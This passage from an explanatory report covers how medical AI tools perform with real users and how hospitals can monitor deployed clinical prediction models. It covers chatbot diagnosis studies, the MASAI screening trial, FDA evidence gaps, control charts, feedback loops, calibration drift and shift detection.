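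The models reached the 94.9% when the researchers gave them the doctors' full text. In conversation with participants, the three models mentioned a relevant condition in 66%, 67% and 73% of cases, so their success rate had already fallen by about a quarter before users read the answers. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out necessary information, and in nine of those 16 the user gave no further information. The models also gave inconsistent advice. When two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, the models correctly told one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

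About half of what remained was lost when participants wrote their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% were relevant, so they did only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the models' suggestions.

Doctors address the first problem by asking questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. In 66 cases, the diagnosis made after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history matched the one finally accepted. A chatbot that answers whatever the user types, without asking questions, misses much of that information.

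Bean and colleagues also tried two tests that did not require recruiting people, and either would have led a developer to expect better results than real users got. In the first, models answered 236 matching questions from medical licensing exams. Their scores were largely uncorrelated with how participants did, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. In the second, a language model played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did, and their scores on a given scenario were unrelated to those of real participants.

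One limit of the study is that its participants were not ill or frightened. The scenarios also covered common conditions that many people can recognise without help, which probably favoured the control group. The researchers collected the data between August and October 2024, and all three models are now far behind the best ones. More medical knowledge could add little to the 94.9%, but a newer model might ask better questions and explain its answer more clearly, which is where most of the loss occurred. It could also be much better at choosing the right response, where even the models alone scored only 56.3%.

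No published study seems to have repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The closest match is a trial from Huazhong University of Science and Technology, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, which compared people using DeepSeek with people using a search engine. It lists 6,360 participants and an end date of July 2025, but the results do not appear to be public. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* covers a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, and found that it advised too little urgency in 52% of emergencies. That test had no human users, so it measured only the product's output.

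More recent evidence shows that the design of the conversation matters. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a Google chatbot for people about to see a doctor. All used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same screen. The control version had only minimal instructions, while the structured versions were told to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect and draw up questions for the doctor. After the chat, 73.8% of people using the structured versions felt prepared, compared with 57.0% in the control group. Doctors who did not know which version they were reading rated 67.2% of the structured conversations as comprehensive, compared with 50.6% of the control conversations.

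Those differences are large for a change of instructions, but they come from the participants who stayed. The researchers randomised 5,960 adults, of whom 1,656 opened the tool and 802 had a conversation that the study counted. The doctors reviewed only completed sessions. Their ratings did not correlate significantly with the patients' own, so a patient who feels well prepared may not be. The study also did not establish whether anyone's appointment went better.

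### Trusting the output too much, or too little

*Over-reliance* means accepting a wrong output that the user would otherwise have rejected. A common remedy is to show users the evidence for an output so that they can check the output themselves. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this remedy with 46 doctors in dermatology from 21 countries. Each doctor answered 16 exam-style questions alone, then saw a language model's answers with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. The doctors judged whether the passages supported the model's answers and could change their own.

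The doctors' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. Doctors were more likely to follow the model if they thought a citation supported it, whether it was right or wrong. When the model was right, doctors who had been wrong adopted its answer 76.9% of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34% of the time if they did not. When the model was wrong, doctors who had been right kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if one did.

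The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the apparent support at random, so wrong answers that seemed to have a good source may have been more convincing anyway. It was also reasonable for the doctors to trust answers that seemed supported. On questions where most of them saw support for the model's answer, it was right 92.9% of the time, against 65.8% on the others. Showing sources gave them a useful signal, but it fails when a wrong answer seems well supported, and those are the errors doctors most need to catch.

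These doctors lost more correct answers by trusting the model too little than by trusting it too much. In 61 cases a doctor who was wrong did not adopt the model's correct answer, while in 17 cases a doctor gave up a correct answer for the model's wrong one. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, the model alone was right 87.5% of the time, so the doctors might have scored higher by copying it. Bean and colleagues cite two earlier studies with the same pattern, one on chest X-rays and one on diagnosis, in which doctors with AI help did worse than the AI alone.

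Doctors still need to judge the output for themselves. An exam question contains all the necessary facts, but a model on a ward may lack a blood result or be given another patient's scan, and the doctor may be the only person able to notice. A hospital can measure separately how often staff ignore correct alerts and how often they accept wrong ones. If staff mostly ignore correct alerts, the hospital needs to persuade them that the alerts are worth reading, but more persuasion would make things worse if they mostly accept wrong ones.

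### Tools that did what people expected

The best evidence that AI can meet expectations in routine use comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results of MASAI, a randomised trial. In ordinary Swedish screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. According to Lund University, the AI in the trial gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

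Interim results had already shown 44% less reading work and 29% more cancers detected, according to ICT&health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). But finding more cancers isn't necessarily good for patients, since some grow too slowly to do harm. The final analysis therefore counted *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. According to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), the researchers randomised 105,934 women and found 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group.

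That is 12% fewer, but with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 cancers, and a difference of 11 could easily arise by chance. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes it as a reduction due to the AI, which is more than the trial supports. The trial did establish that interval cancers were not meaningfully more common with AI, even though radiologists had much less work. There is stronger evidence that sensitivity was higher with AI. epocrates reports 73.8% for double reading, significantly lower than with AI, and the cancer rates imply about 80% for the AI group. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so AI-supported screening detected more cancers without causing more false alarms.

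The MASAI trial probably went well partly because most of the screening process stayed the same. Sweden already had standard equipment, regular invitations and a route from a suspicious mammogram to treatment, and a radiologist still read every image. AI would save less work in a country where one radiologist normally reads each mammogram, and that country would need its own comparison.

Two randomised trials in 2026 provide a similar contrast in education. Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* reports that eight weeks of lessons in which teachers led the use of its Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained most. In *One Click Away*, Oreopoulos and Low studied 18 middle schools in Tennessee that used Khan Academy's online lessons. Gains were small, and adding an AI tutor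 made little difference to them. However, students seldom opened the tutor, so the result is weak evidence about how well it teaches. The countries, products and lessons also differed between the trials, so the teachers' role may not fully explain the difference in results.

### How seldom anyone measures the outcome

MASAI is unusual in having followed patients at all. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had authorised by December 5, 2025.

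| | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised | 1,357 | 100% |
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Results posted in the trial registry | 12 | 0.9% |
| Results in a peer-reviewed journal | 12 | 0.9% |
| Main measure was an outcome for patients | 3 | 0.2% |

The review uses "an outcome for patients" to mean things such as death, serious illness, daily functioning or quality of life. Of the 34 trials, 28 mainly measured diagnostic accuracy or a similar proxy, and three measured effects on work, such as efficiency. The count of 34 may be too high, because the review's own breakdown classes four of the trials as retrospective. Radiology accounts for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the devices with trials.

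The title overstates the finding. The researchers identified trials mainly by following registry links in the FDA's summaries, so they may have missed one that a university started after a device went on sale. They did not systematically search for unregistered studies, and they did not compare these devices with ones that don't use AI, which may have as little evidence. ASCO AI in Oncology's *FDA-Cleared AI Faces an Evidence Gap* (2026) points out that the review does not show that the other devices are unsafe or ineffective.

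However, an earlier count that used different methods also found few trials. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 devices that the FDA had cleared by 2023. Only 368 had a reported study design, and six of those were randomised trials. Even if the 2026 review found only one in ten of the trials with patient outcomes, about 98% of devices would still have none.

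### Should every tool have to pass an outcome trial?

Abulibdeh and colleagues think the law should require far more. They propose tests on varied past data before authorisation, then a prospective study of at least 500 patients in normal working conditions, and finally, after authorisation, a trial measuring outcomes in at least 2,000 patients at several centres. They compare this with the staged trials that new drugs must pass.

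The Thai and Oxford studies are a good argument for the middle stage, a test with real users in a real workplace. In both studies, the model did well on its own, and difficulties appeared only when real people used it. In the Oxford study, neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these difficulties. The test need not be large, since eleven clinics in Thailand were enough to expose the problem with lighting.

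The case for the last stage is weaker as a general rule. Part of the difficulty is statistical. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two event rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

A fixed minimum of 2,000 participants is enough for common outcomes with large effects but far too small for rare ones. If a sepsis alert cut deaths among patients with sepsis from 20% to 15%, a trial would need about 900 of these patients per group, which is within the 2,000. A trial would need about 590,000 women per group to confirm that AI reduces interval cancers from 1.76 to 1.55 per 1,000, more than ten times as many per group as MASAI had.

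The other objections to such trials are cost and time. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that developers update software so quickly that the version being tested may be obsolete before a trial ends. Small companies could not pay for these trials, and if the tool worked, the delay would harm patients. A trial that measures patient survival would be excessive for a program that outlines an organ on a scan to save a technician ten minutes.

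Older evidence can sometimes replace the last step. If trials have already shown that treating a disease at a certain stage saves patients' sight, the maker of a screening program needs to show only that the program finds patients at that stage and that they reach treatment. This reasoning fails if the program finds different patients from those in the old trials. A more sensitive reader of mammograms may find smaller and slower-growing cancers, for which the benefit of treatment is less certain, so MASAI had to count interval cancers instead of relying on detection.

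It is therefore fair to require an outcome trial when nobody knows whether the action a tool prompts helps patients, as with many sepsis alerts, or when the tool removes a human check or chooses a treatment. For most other tools, it is more reasonable to require a study of whether staff act differently and whether the right patients receive care sooner. A hospital can often get that evidence cheaply by introducing the tool one ward at a time, in random order, and comparing the wards that have it with those still waiting. It has to plan this before the launch, because no comparison group remains once every ward has the tool.

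## Monitoring performance when outcomes are known

A trial or a ward-by-ward launch measures a system's performance for a few months, but a hospital may then use the system for years while the hospital's data drift. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after release.

Monitoring is easiest when the hospital soon learns what happened to each patient. Even then, a sound system can look faulty by chance, and a useful alert can look like a false alarm because it helped prevent the event it predicted.

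### The monitoring loop

The basic procedure has six steps:

1. Log every prediction. The software stores the inputs as they stood at that moment, the output, the time and the model version. It should also record whether staff saw the alert and how they treated the patient.
2. Join each prediction to its outcome label, using the same definition of the outcome as the original test.
3. Compute the metric over a window, such as the last month or the last 100 alerts.
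4. Compare the result with the expected value.
5. Raise an alarm if the shortfall is too large.
6. Investigate, then decide whether to repair the system, update it or switch it off.

(The program raises *alerts* about patients, while the monitoring system raises *alarms* about the program.)

Guan and colleagues write the fourth and fifth steps as a single condition. The monitoring system raises an alarm when

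current metric < baseline metric − δ

where δ is the largest drop the hospital will tolerate. If the expected PPV is 30% and δ is five percentage points, the alarm sounds whenever PPV falls below 25%. But a window of 100 alerts will show a PPV below 25% about one time in nine even if nothing has changed, so the hospital also needs a way to allow for chance.

An ordinary significance test is designed for a single comparison. At the usual 5% level, it gives a false alarm one time in 20 when performance hasn't changed. A hospital that tests each month's data separately therefore has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95¹²), and with weekly tests the chance is 93%. Retesting a growing dataset after each new patient doesn't solve the problem, because someone who tests often enough will eventually get a significant result by chance.

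### Control charts and the cumulative sum

Factories have long used control charts to deal with this problem. In *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement*, Feng, Phillips and colleagues (2022) recommend that hospitals set up teams to apply the same tools to AI. The tools are meant to separate *common-cause variation*, the ordinary scatter of a stable process, from *special-cause variation*, which occurs when something has changed.

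The simplest control chart plots the metric for each period between two fixed limits. With 100 alerts a month and an expected PPV of 30%, the standard error is √(0.3 × 0.7 / 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The usual limits, three standard errors either side, are 16% and 44%. This chart quickly detects a sudden collapse, such as one caused by a broken data feed. But if PPV fell to 20%, each month's result would have only about a one-in-five chance of falling below the lower limit, so an alarm would take about five months on average. Narrower limits would shorten the wait but cause more false alarms.

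A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, detects smaller declines by carrying evidence over from one alert to the next:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log-likelihood ratio)

The log-likelihood ratio compares how probable the latest result is under a degraded PPV with how probable it is under the expected one. The hospital must choose both values in advance. Suppose it expects 30% and wants to catch a fall to 20%. Each correct alert then adds ln(0.2/0.3), or −0.405, to the sum, and each false alert adds ln(0.8/0.7), or 0.134. Three false alerts in a row take the sum from 0 to 0.40, and one correct alert brings it back to 0. Because the sum never goes below zero, a long run of good results cannot offset a later decline. The alarm sounds when the sum reaches 3.

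While PPV is 30%, the average step is −0.028, so the sum stays near zero. If PPV falls to 20%, the average step becomes 0.2 × (−0.405) + 0.8 × 0.134, or about 0.0257. Dividing 3 by 0.0257 gives a rough detection time of 117 alerts. The exact average detection time is nearer 90 alerts, because the floor at zero cancels some of the downward steps.

A higher alarm level makes false alarms rarer but detection slower:

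| Alarm level | Average alerts to detect a fall to 20% | Average alerts between false alarms at 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55 | 230 |
| 3 | 90 | 700 |
| 4 | 130 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 165 | 6,000 |

At level 3, a small hospital with 10 alerts a week would take about nine weeks to detect the fall and would get a false alarm roughly every 16 months. A large hospital with 200 alerts a week would detect it in about three days but get a false alarm every three or four weeks. The large hospital should therefore choose level 5, where it would get a false alarm about every seven months and still detect the fall within a week. Level 5 is harder to justify for the small hospital, which would then take four months to detect the fall.

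These figures depend on the starting value being right. If the true PPV had been 27% all along, the chart set at level 3 would raise an alarm about every 310 alerts, even though nothing had changed. They also depend on the size of the fall. A drop to 25% would take about 200 alerts to detect. Sensitivity needs its own chart, which is updated only when a patient turns out to have the disease.

*SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a free software package that can draw these charts. The package accepts either the two rates, or the expected rate and an odds ratio. It can also adjust for each patient's risk, so that a month with unusually sick patients does not trigger an alarm by itself.

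### From an alarm to a cause

An alarm shows that something has probably changed, without identifying what. Feng, Phillips and colleagues suggest running separate charts on the inputs and on the prediction errors. They simulated a program that forecasts blood pressure and changed both the patients' starting pressure and the relationship between inputs and outcome at the 30th patient, and the alarm came at the 35th. If only the input chart had changed, the team would have first checked the patients or the measuring equipment, while a change in the errors suggests a new relationship between inputs and outcome.

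Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022), in *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, replayed records from the University of California, San Francisco, to test a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart on a model that predicts nausea after surgery. They trained the model on data from January 2018 to May 2019 and began monitoring in December 2019. The alarm came in late 2020, but the chart had started to climb in May. By then the anaesthesia department had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, the pandemic had altered which patients had surgery, and the virus had affected many patients' health. The team could not tell from the chart which of these changes was responsible.

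### How performance has drifted

Users should expect the performance of an unchanging model to decline, according to *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement by five radiology societies. Evidence from prediction models shows that calibration often deteriorates over the years while the ranking of patients stays much the same.

*Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) followed seven models built on 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals. Over the next nine years, all seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, but they increasingly overpredicted that risk. The overprediction grew steadily in the regression models and stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Davis (2017), in *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, links the rising overprediction to the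 falling rate of kidney injury, since the models still predicted risks typical of 2003.

More recent studies have found the same pattern. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* applied a model trained on emergency visits from 2016 and 2017 to the following six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to 0.875, but the average daily error in its bed forecast grew from 0.04 to 7.42 beds. Most of the deterioration came between 2020 and 2022. A manager using the forecast to plan staffing would have noticed the problem long before anyone monitoring the AUROC.

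Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four systems at one health care organisation for 18 to 24 months after launch, during which the models did not change. The calibration slope in the table is *b* from the recalibration formula, so a slope below one means the predictions are too extreme.

| System | AUROC before launch | AUROC after month 6 | Slope before launch | Slope after month 6 |
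|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.85 |
| Outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.89 |

For the first two systems, the slope had already fallen to 0.88 and 0.86 in the first six months, while AUROC had dropped by only 0.01. The last system is an exception, with the largest drop in AUROC and the smallest in slope. Kopanitsa found that the loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients, but such associations don't establish the cause. The two systems with the worst calibration were also the ones that prompted staff to act quickly, and successful treatment could have prevented some of the events they predicted.

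Drift in a model's performance does not always affect patients. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* found that AUROCs stayed stable, and that calibration shifted in models for delirium and sepsis without making them less useful for decisions. If doctors act on any predicted risk above 20%, a drop from 60% to 50% does not change what they do. A hospital should therefore base its tolerance for drift on the decision that the prediction informs.

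Updating on a fixed schedule is probably not the best response. The kidney study recommends updating when drift is rapid instead of only once or twice a year. In the emergency-department simulation, retraining every six months raised the average AUROC from 0.875 to 0.893, and retraining every three months did no better.

### Alerts that prevent what they predict

The calculations so far assume that an alert does not affect the outcome used to judge it. This is roughly true for a program that detects an existing disease, since treating a blood clot does not change the fact that the patient had one, but it is false for a program that warns of a future event staff can prevent.

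Suppose a program raises alerts for 100 patients, 30 of whom would have a dangerous drop in blood pressure without treatment. Its true PPV is 30%. Nurses treat all 100, and the treatment prevents half of the events. Only 15 patients have the event, so the measured PPV is 15%. The CUSUM chart described above would raise an alarm after about 50 alerts, even though the program was working as its maker promised. If the treatment had prevented every event, the measured PPV would have been zero.

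*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* describes the distortion with two quantities, how much more often an alert leads to treatment and how often the treatment works. If no flagged patient would have been treated without the alert, and doctors choose whom to treat regardless of who would have had the event, then

measured PPV = true PPV × (1 − share treated × share of events prevented)

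If 80% of flagged patients are treated and the treatment prevents half of their events, a true PPV of 30% appears as 18%. A hospital sees only the 18%, and rarely knows how well the treatment works in its own patients. If the treatment prevents 30% of events, the same 18% implies a true PPV of about 24%. If it prevents none, the true PPV is 18% and the program really has deteriorated.

The hospital could accept the lower figure as a new baseline and watch for further changes, but this works only while doctors respond to alerts in the same way. If they come to trust the program and the share of alerts they treat rises from 40% to 80%, the measured PPV falls from 24% to 18% even though the program is no worse. Missing a real decline is more dangerous. If the true PPV falls from 30% to 22.5% while doctors lose trust in the program and cut treatment from 80% of alerts to 40%, the measured PPV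 stays at 18%.

Trust in an AI system does change in practice. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues discuss TREWS, a sepsis warning system that led doctors to order antibiotics sooner and reduced deaths. Doctors' earlier experience with TREWS affected how likely they were to respond to its alerts.

Good measured performance can also hide harm. Suppose a model predicts that certain patients will die soon, and 60% of them would die with full treatment. If doctors withhold treatment because of the prediction and 80% die, the model's measured positive predictive value (PPV) rises from 60% to 80%. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* analyses such cases and notes that a fall in a model's ability to rank patients by risk may mean that using it has helped.

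Alerts can also determine which cases of disease doctors find, an effect statisticians call *verification bias*. The clot program from the earlier example flagged 40 of 50 patients with clots, and each flagged patient got a scan. If doctors later found only four of the ten missed clots, the hospital would calculate a sensitivity of 40/44, or 91%, instead of the true 80%. Scanning a random sample of unflagged patients would correct the estimate, but some of those scans would be unnecessary.

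### Why retraining can make things worse

When a program appears to overpredict, retraining it on recent data can remove alerts that patients need. Even if the data are accurate, they describe the risk with treatment, while the nurse needs to know the risk without it. In the blood pressure example, the retrained model would predict a 15% risk for patients like these. If staff see an alert only above 20%, the alerts would stop, nurses would no longer treat these patients, and the event rate would return to 30 in every 100. The next round of retraining would then restore the alerts.

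Scotland has had to consider this with SPARRA, a score that predicts emergency hospital admissions. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* notes that when researchers were building the fourth version, family doctors could already see the third and might act on it. Some patients would therefore appear to be at low risk because their doctor had responded to the old score. Replacing the old score with one trained on those outcomes could remove the warning that had kept these patients out of hospital.

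### Recovering the true performance

Researchers have proposed three main remedies, and each has an ethical or statistical cost.

A hospital can check how often the program is right by hiding a random share of its alerts. The program still makes a prediction for every patient, but the patients behind the hidden alerts get ordinary care, so their outcomes show whether the predictions were correct. Feng, Phillips and colleagues consider this statistically the best approach but say its ethics need examination, because hospital quality projects normally allow only minor departures from standard care. In the example, every 100 hidden alerts would mean 15 events that treatment could have prevented. Monitoring would also be slow, because a small hospital that hid one alert in ten would have one usable alert a week and would take about 90 weeks to detect the fall from 30% to 20%.

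Hiding some alerts is easier to justify when nobody knows whether the alert helps, because it then also serves as a trial of the program's effect on patients. Once there is good evidence that the alert saves lives, hiding it just to keep a monitoring chart accurate is hard to defend.

**Modelling treatment.** Analysts can instead estimate each patient's chance of going untreated and give more weight to untreated patients for whom that chance was low. If doctors leave one in ten patients of a certain kind untreated, each untreated patient of that kind counts as ten. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) sets out two assumptions behind this method. Every kind of patient must have some chance of going untreated, and the records must contain everything that affects both the doctor's choice and the patient's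 risk. The hospital cannot check the second assumption from the data. The first becomes less plausible as the program improves, because doctors then treat nearly everyone it flags. If they treat 98%, each untreated patient counts as 50, and the estimate becomes as unstable as importance weighting between hospitals with few similar patients. Analysts also need a period after launch to learn how doctors respond to the program before monitoring can begin.

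A hospital can monitor a model using only untreated patients, whose outcomes have not been altered by treatment. These patients tend to have lower risks than treated patients, so the model's AUROC or overall error rate in this group would be misleading. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues show that the hospital can still monitor calibration or PPV in this group if either of two conditions holds. The first is that, among patients with the same predicted risk and other recorded characteristics, the decision to treat is unrelated to the risk without treatment. The second is that any difference in risk between untreated patients and all patients with the same prediction stays constant. For example, if the untreated patients' risk is always five percentage points lower, a later rise in risk will still show up in full.

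This third method doesn't withhold alerts from anyone, but it provides little data on flagged patients, for whom the program matters most. If doctors treat 90% of them, the hospital again needs about 900 alerts to collect 90 usable ones. In the 2022 simulations, heavy trust in the model greatly delayed detection when the change mainly affected high-risk patients, but not when it affected high-risk and low-risk patients equally. When doctors' choices shifted at the same time as the model's performance, the chance of detecting the problem fell by 30%.

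The 2023 study compared six ways of monitoring a simulated program that predicts unplanned returns to hospital, along with a naive chart that ignored treatment. The naive chart raised an alarm fastest in some settings and was among the slowest in others. Assigning treatment at random did not always speed up detection, because it left fewer patients in the more common treatment group. The most powerful methods checked whether predicted risks were too extreme for any group of patients, and did not need to give rare cases extra weight. However, staff may find their alarms hard to interpret, because an alarm may reflect a small group for whom the model was never well calibrated.

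*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of such feedback in many fields, also lists a method meant to separate changes caused by a model from changes with an outside source. But causal methods work only if the model's effect can be identified. For most hospitals, the practical minimum is to record who received treatment and chart treated and untreated patients separately. A fall in measured PPV only among treated patients may mean that treatment is working better, while a fall in both groups is a stronger reason to suspect the program.

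### Groups hidden by the average

An overall metric can stay almost constant while performance drops sharply for one group. Suppose 10% of alerts concern patients from one ethnic group, and the PPV of those alerts falls from 30% to 15% while the PPV of the rest stays at 30%. The overall PPV falls only to 28.5%. At that value the average step in the CUSUM is still negative, so it would raise an alarm only by chance.

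A separate chart for the group would detect the fall after about 50 of the group's alerts. That takes two or three weeks at the large hospital, where the group accounts for 20 alerts a week, and about a year at the small hospital.

More charts also produce more false alarms. A hospital that keeps one overall chart and others by sex, age, ethnic group and ward records every alert on five charts. At level 3, it would get a false alarm about every 140 alerts instead of every 700. Raising the level to about 4.5 would restore the original rate, but detecting a fall to 20% would then take nearly 150 alerts from the affected group instead of 90. Dolin and colleagues point to newer procedures that limit the proportion of alarms that are false across many monitors. These help a hospital use its data more efficiently, but they don't provide more cases from small groups.

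The best evidence on how model performance diverges between groups over time comes from Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*. They used data from 2013 operations at US veterans' hospitals to build three models predicting death, readmission and pneumonia within 30 days. They followed the models through 2023, using about 1.74 million operations in all. They did this once with the models left unchanged and once recalibrating them whenever calibration worsened in the whole population.

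The pneumonia model became less accurate for both Black and White patients, but more so for Black patients. Recalibration improved accuracy in both groups without closing the gap. The gap in accuracy between women and men widened in all three original models. Recalibration returned it to about its initial level for readmission, reduced its growth for death and made no difference for pneumonia. Updating sometimes increased a gap. In the pneumonia model, for example, it improved calibration more for men, who had 91% of the operations and so dominated the update data.

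The gap between groups can grow on one metric while shrinking on another. In the original pneumonia model, the accuracy gap between women and men grew, but the calibration gap shrank because calibration worsened for men, which helped neither group. A hospital should look at each group's performance as well as the difference between groups, and decide beforehand which metric matters for the decision the model supports.

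Small numbers limited even this study. In the initial test, the model for deaths had a sensitivity 8.6 percentage points higher for women than for men, but the 95% interval ran from 22.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher. Davis and colleagues could not compare patients of other races. Native American and Alaska Native patients had about 290 operations per quarter nationwide, which would mean about seven cases of pneumonia at the average rate.

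## Monitoring when outcomes are late or missing

A control chart works only if the hospital knows which alerts were correct. Staff may learn within hours whether a flagged patient has a clot, but it can take two years to find out whether a clear mammogram missed a cancer. They might never re-examine an X-ray that a program classified as normal. Until the outcomes arrive, the hospital has only the program's inputs and outputs. Several methods use these to judge performance, but each relies on an assumption that the same data cannot confirm.

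### Identical data, different accuracy

Suppose a program has a single input, whether a blood test is positive, and raises an alert whenever it is. At the hospital that built the program, 240 of 1,000 patients test positive. Hospitals A and B then adopt it, and 380 of 1,000 patients test positive at each. (These figures are invented.)

| | Original hospital | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|---|
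| Alerts | 240 | 380 | 380 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 253 | 320 |
| Missed cases | 40 | 33 | 80 |
| PPV | 67% | 67% | 84% |
| Accuracy | 88% | 84% | 86% |

The inputs and outputs at A and B are identical, so any calculation that uses only these must give the same answer for both. An estimated PPV of 67% would be right at A and 17 percentage points too low at B.

Hospital A has a covariate shift. More patients test positive, but those who do are as likely to have the disease as before. At B the disease is twice as common as at the original hospital, while sensitivity and specificity are still 80% and 90%. An analyst who knew which kind of shift had occurred could fill in the whole column without any new outcome labels. For B, the analyst would solve 0.8 × prevalence + 0.1 × (1 − prevalence) = 0.38, which gives a prevalence of 40%. But the analyst can't tell from the 380 positive tests which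 calculation to use, and both could be wrong. If a contaminated batch of tests had produced the extra positives, the PPV would be far lower than 67%.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proved that this limit is general. Even with complete knowledge of the old data and the new inputs, an analyst can determine a model's new accuracy only if their assumptions about the shift leave just one possible P(Y|X), the probability of each label given the input. They also showed that a method that is right under a covariate shift will be wrong under a prevalence shift, and vice versa.

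### Testing whether the data have changed

Dolin and colleagues propose dividing monitoring into separate hypothesis tests. A hospital first tests whether old and new data could have come from the same distribution. If they differ significantly, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than the hospital will tolerate. If so, staff look for the patients most affected and collect outcome labels for them, which they can use to recalibrate the model. Testing the inputs requires no labels, so the hospital collects them only when it has a reason to.

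For a single variable, such as age, an analyst can use the *Kolmogorov–Smirnov test*. Its statistic, D, is the largest difference between the old and new cumulative shares. If 40% of last year's patients and 52% of this year's are under 50, and the difference is no larger at any other age, D is 0.12. With n patients in each period, the result is significant at the 5% level when D exceeds about 1.36 × √(2/n). That threshold is 0.19 for 100 patients per period, 0.086 for 500 and 0.019 for 10,000. A busy hospital will therefore get alarms about two-percentage-point shifts in the age distribution that have no practical effect, while a small clinic could miss the 12-point shift.

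Testing each variable separately can miss a change in how the variables combine. Low blood pressure might become common among young patients and rare among old ones, while the overall distributions of age and blood pressure stay the same. *Maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD) compares whole patients instead. It uses a function k that is near 1 for two very similar patients and near 0 for two very different ones:

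MMD² = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2 × E[k(old, new)]

The first two terms are the average similarity within each period, and the last is the average similarity between periods. If patients resemble others from their own period more than those from the other, MMD² is above zero. To allow for chance, the analyst randomly reassigns the patients to the two periods many times and checks how often this gives a value as large as the real one. An X-ray has too many pixels for this to work well, so analysts first compress each image into a few hundred numbers or use the model's outputs instead.

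A test can give a significant result even when performance has not suffered. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) showed this by altering two X-ray networks' internal representations of images in ways that each network's final layer ignores, so the predictions stayed the same to about 13 decimal places. An MMD test on the representation raised an alarm all six times, while a test on the outputs raised none. They then made 30 ordinary changes to the images, such as blurring or rotating them. The representation test raised an alarm for 97% of these changes and the output test for 52%.

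The shift in the average prediction was the best guide to how much the predicted risks had worsened. A signal from the representation was a better guide to the loss of AUROC, however, so a hospital can't rely on one signal for every metric. The image changes were artificial, and both networks were only moderately good at ranking patients even before the changes.

Performance can also fall without any change in the inputs. If doctors started giving preventive drugs earlier, the clot program's PPV would fall, and no test on its inputs would detect this unless the inputs included those drugs. A hospital needs outcome labels to find such a change, so the lack of an alarm from input tests is only weak evidence that the program still performs well.

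Some newer methods aim to raise an alarm only when a change is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes one based on disagreement between models and provides statistical guarantees under certain assumptions. The method's detection rate varied noticeably from run to run, so users have to tune it carefully.

### Estimating accuracy from confidence

A hospital would rather have an estimate of accuracy than a warning that something has changed. The simplest estimate is the model's average confidence. Suppose a model classifies three patients, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6 for the classes it predicts. If the probabilities are calibrated, its expected accuracy is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.6) / 3, or about 0.77.

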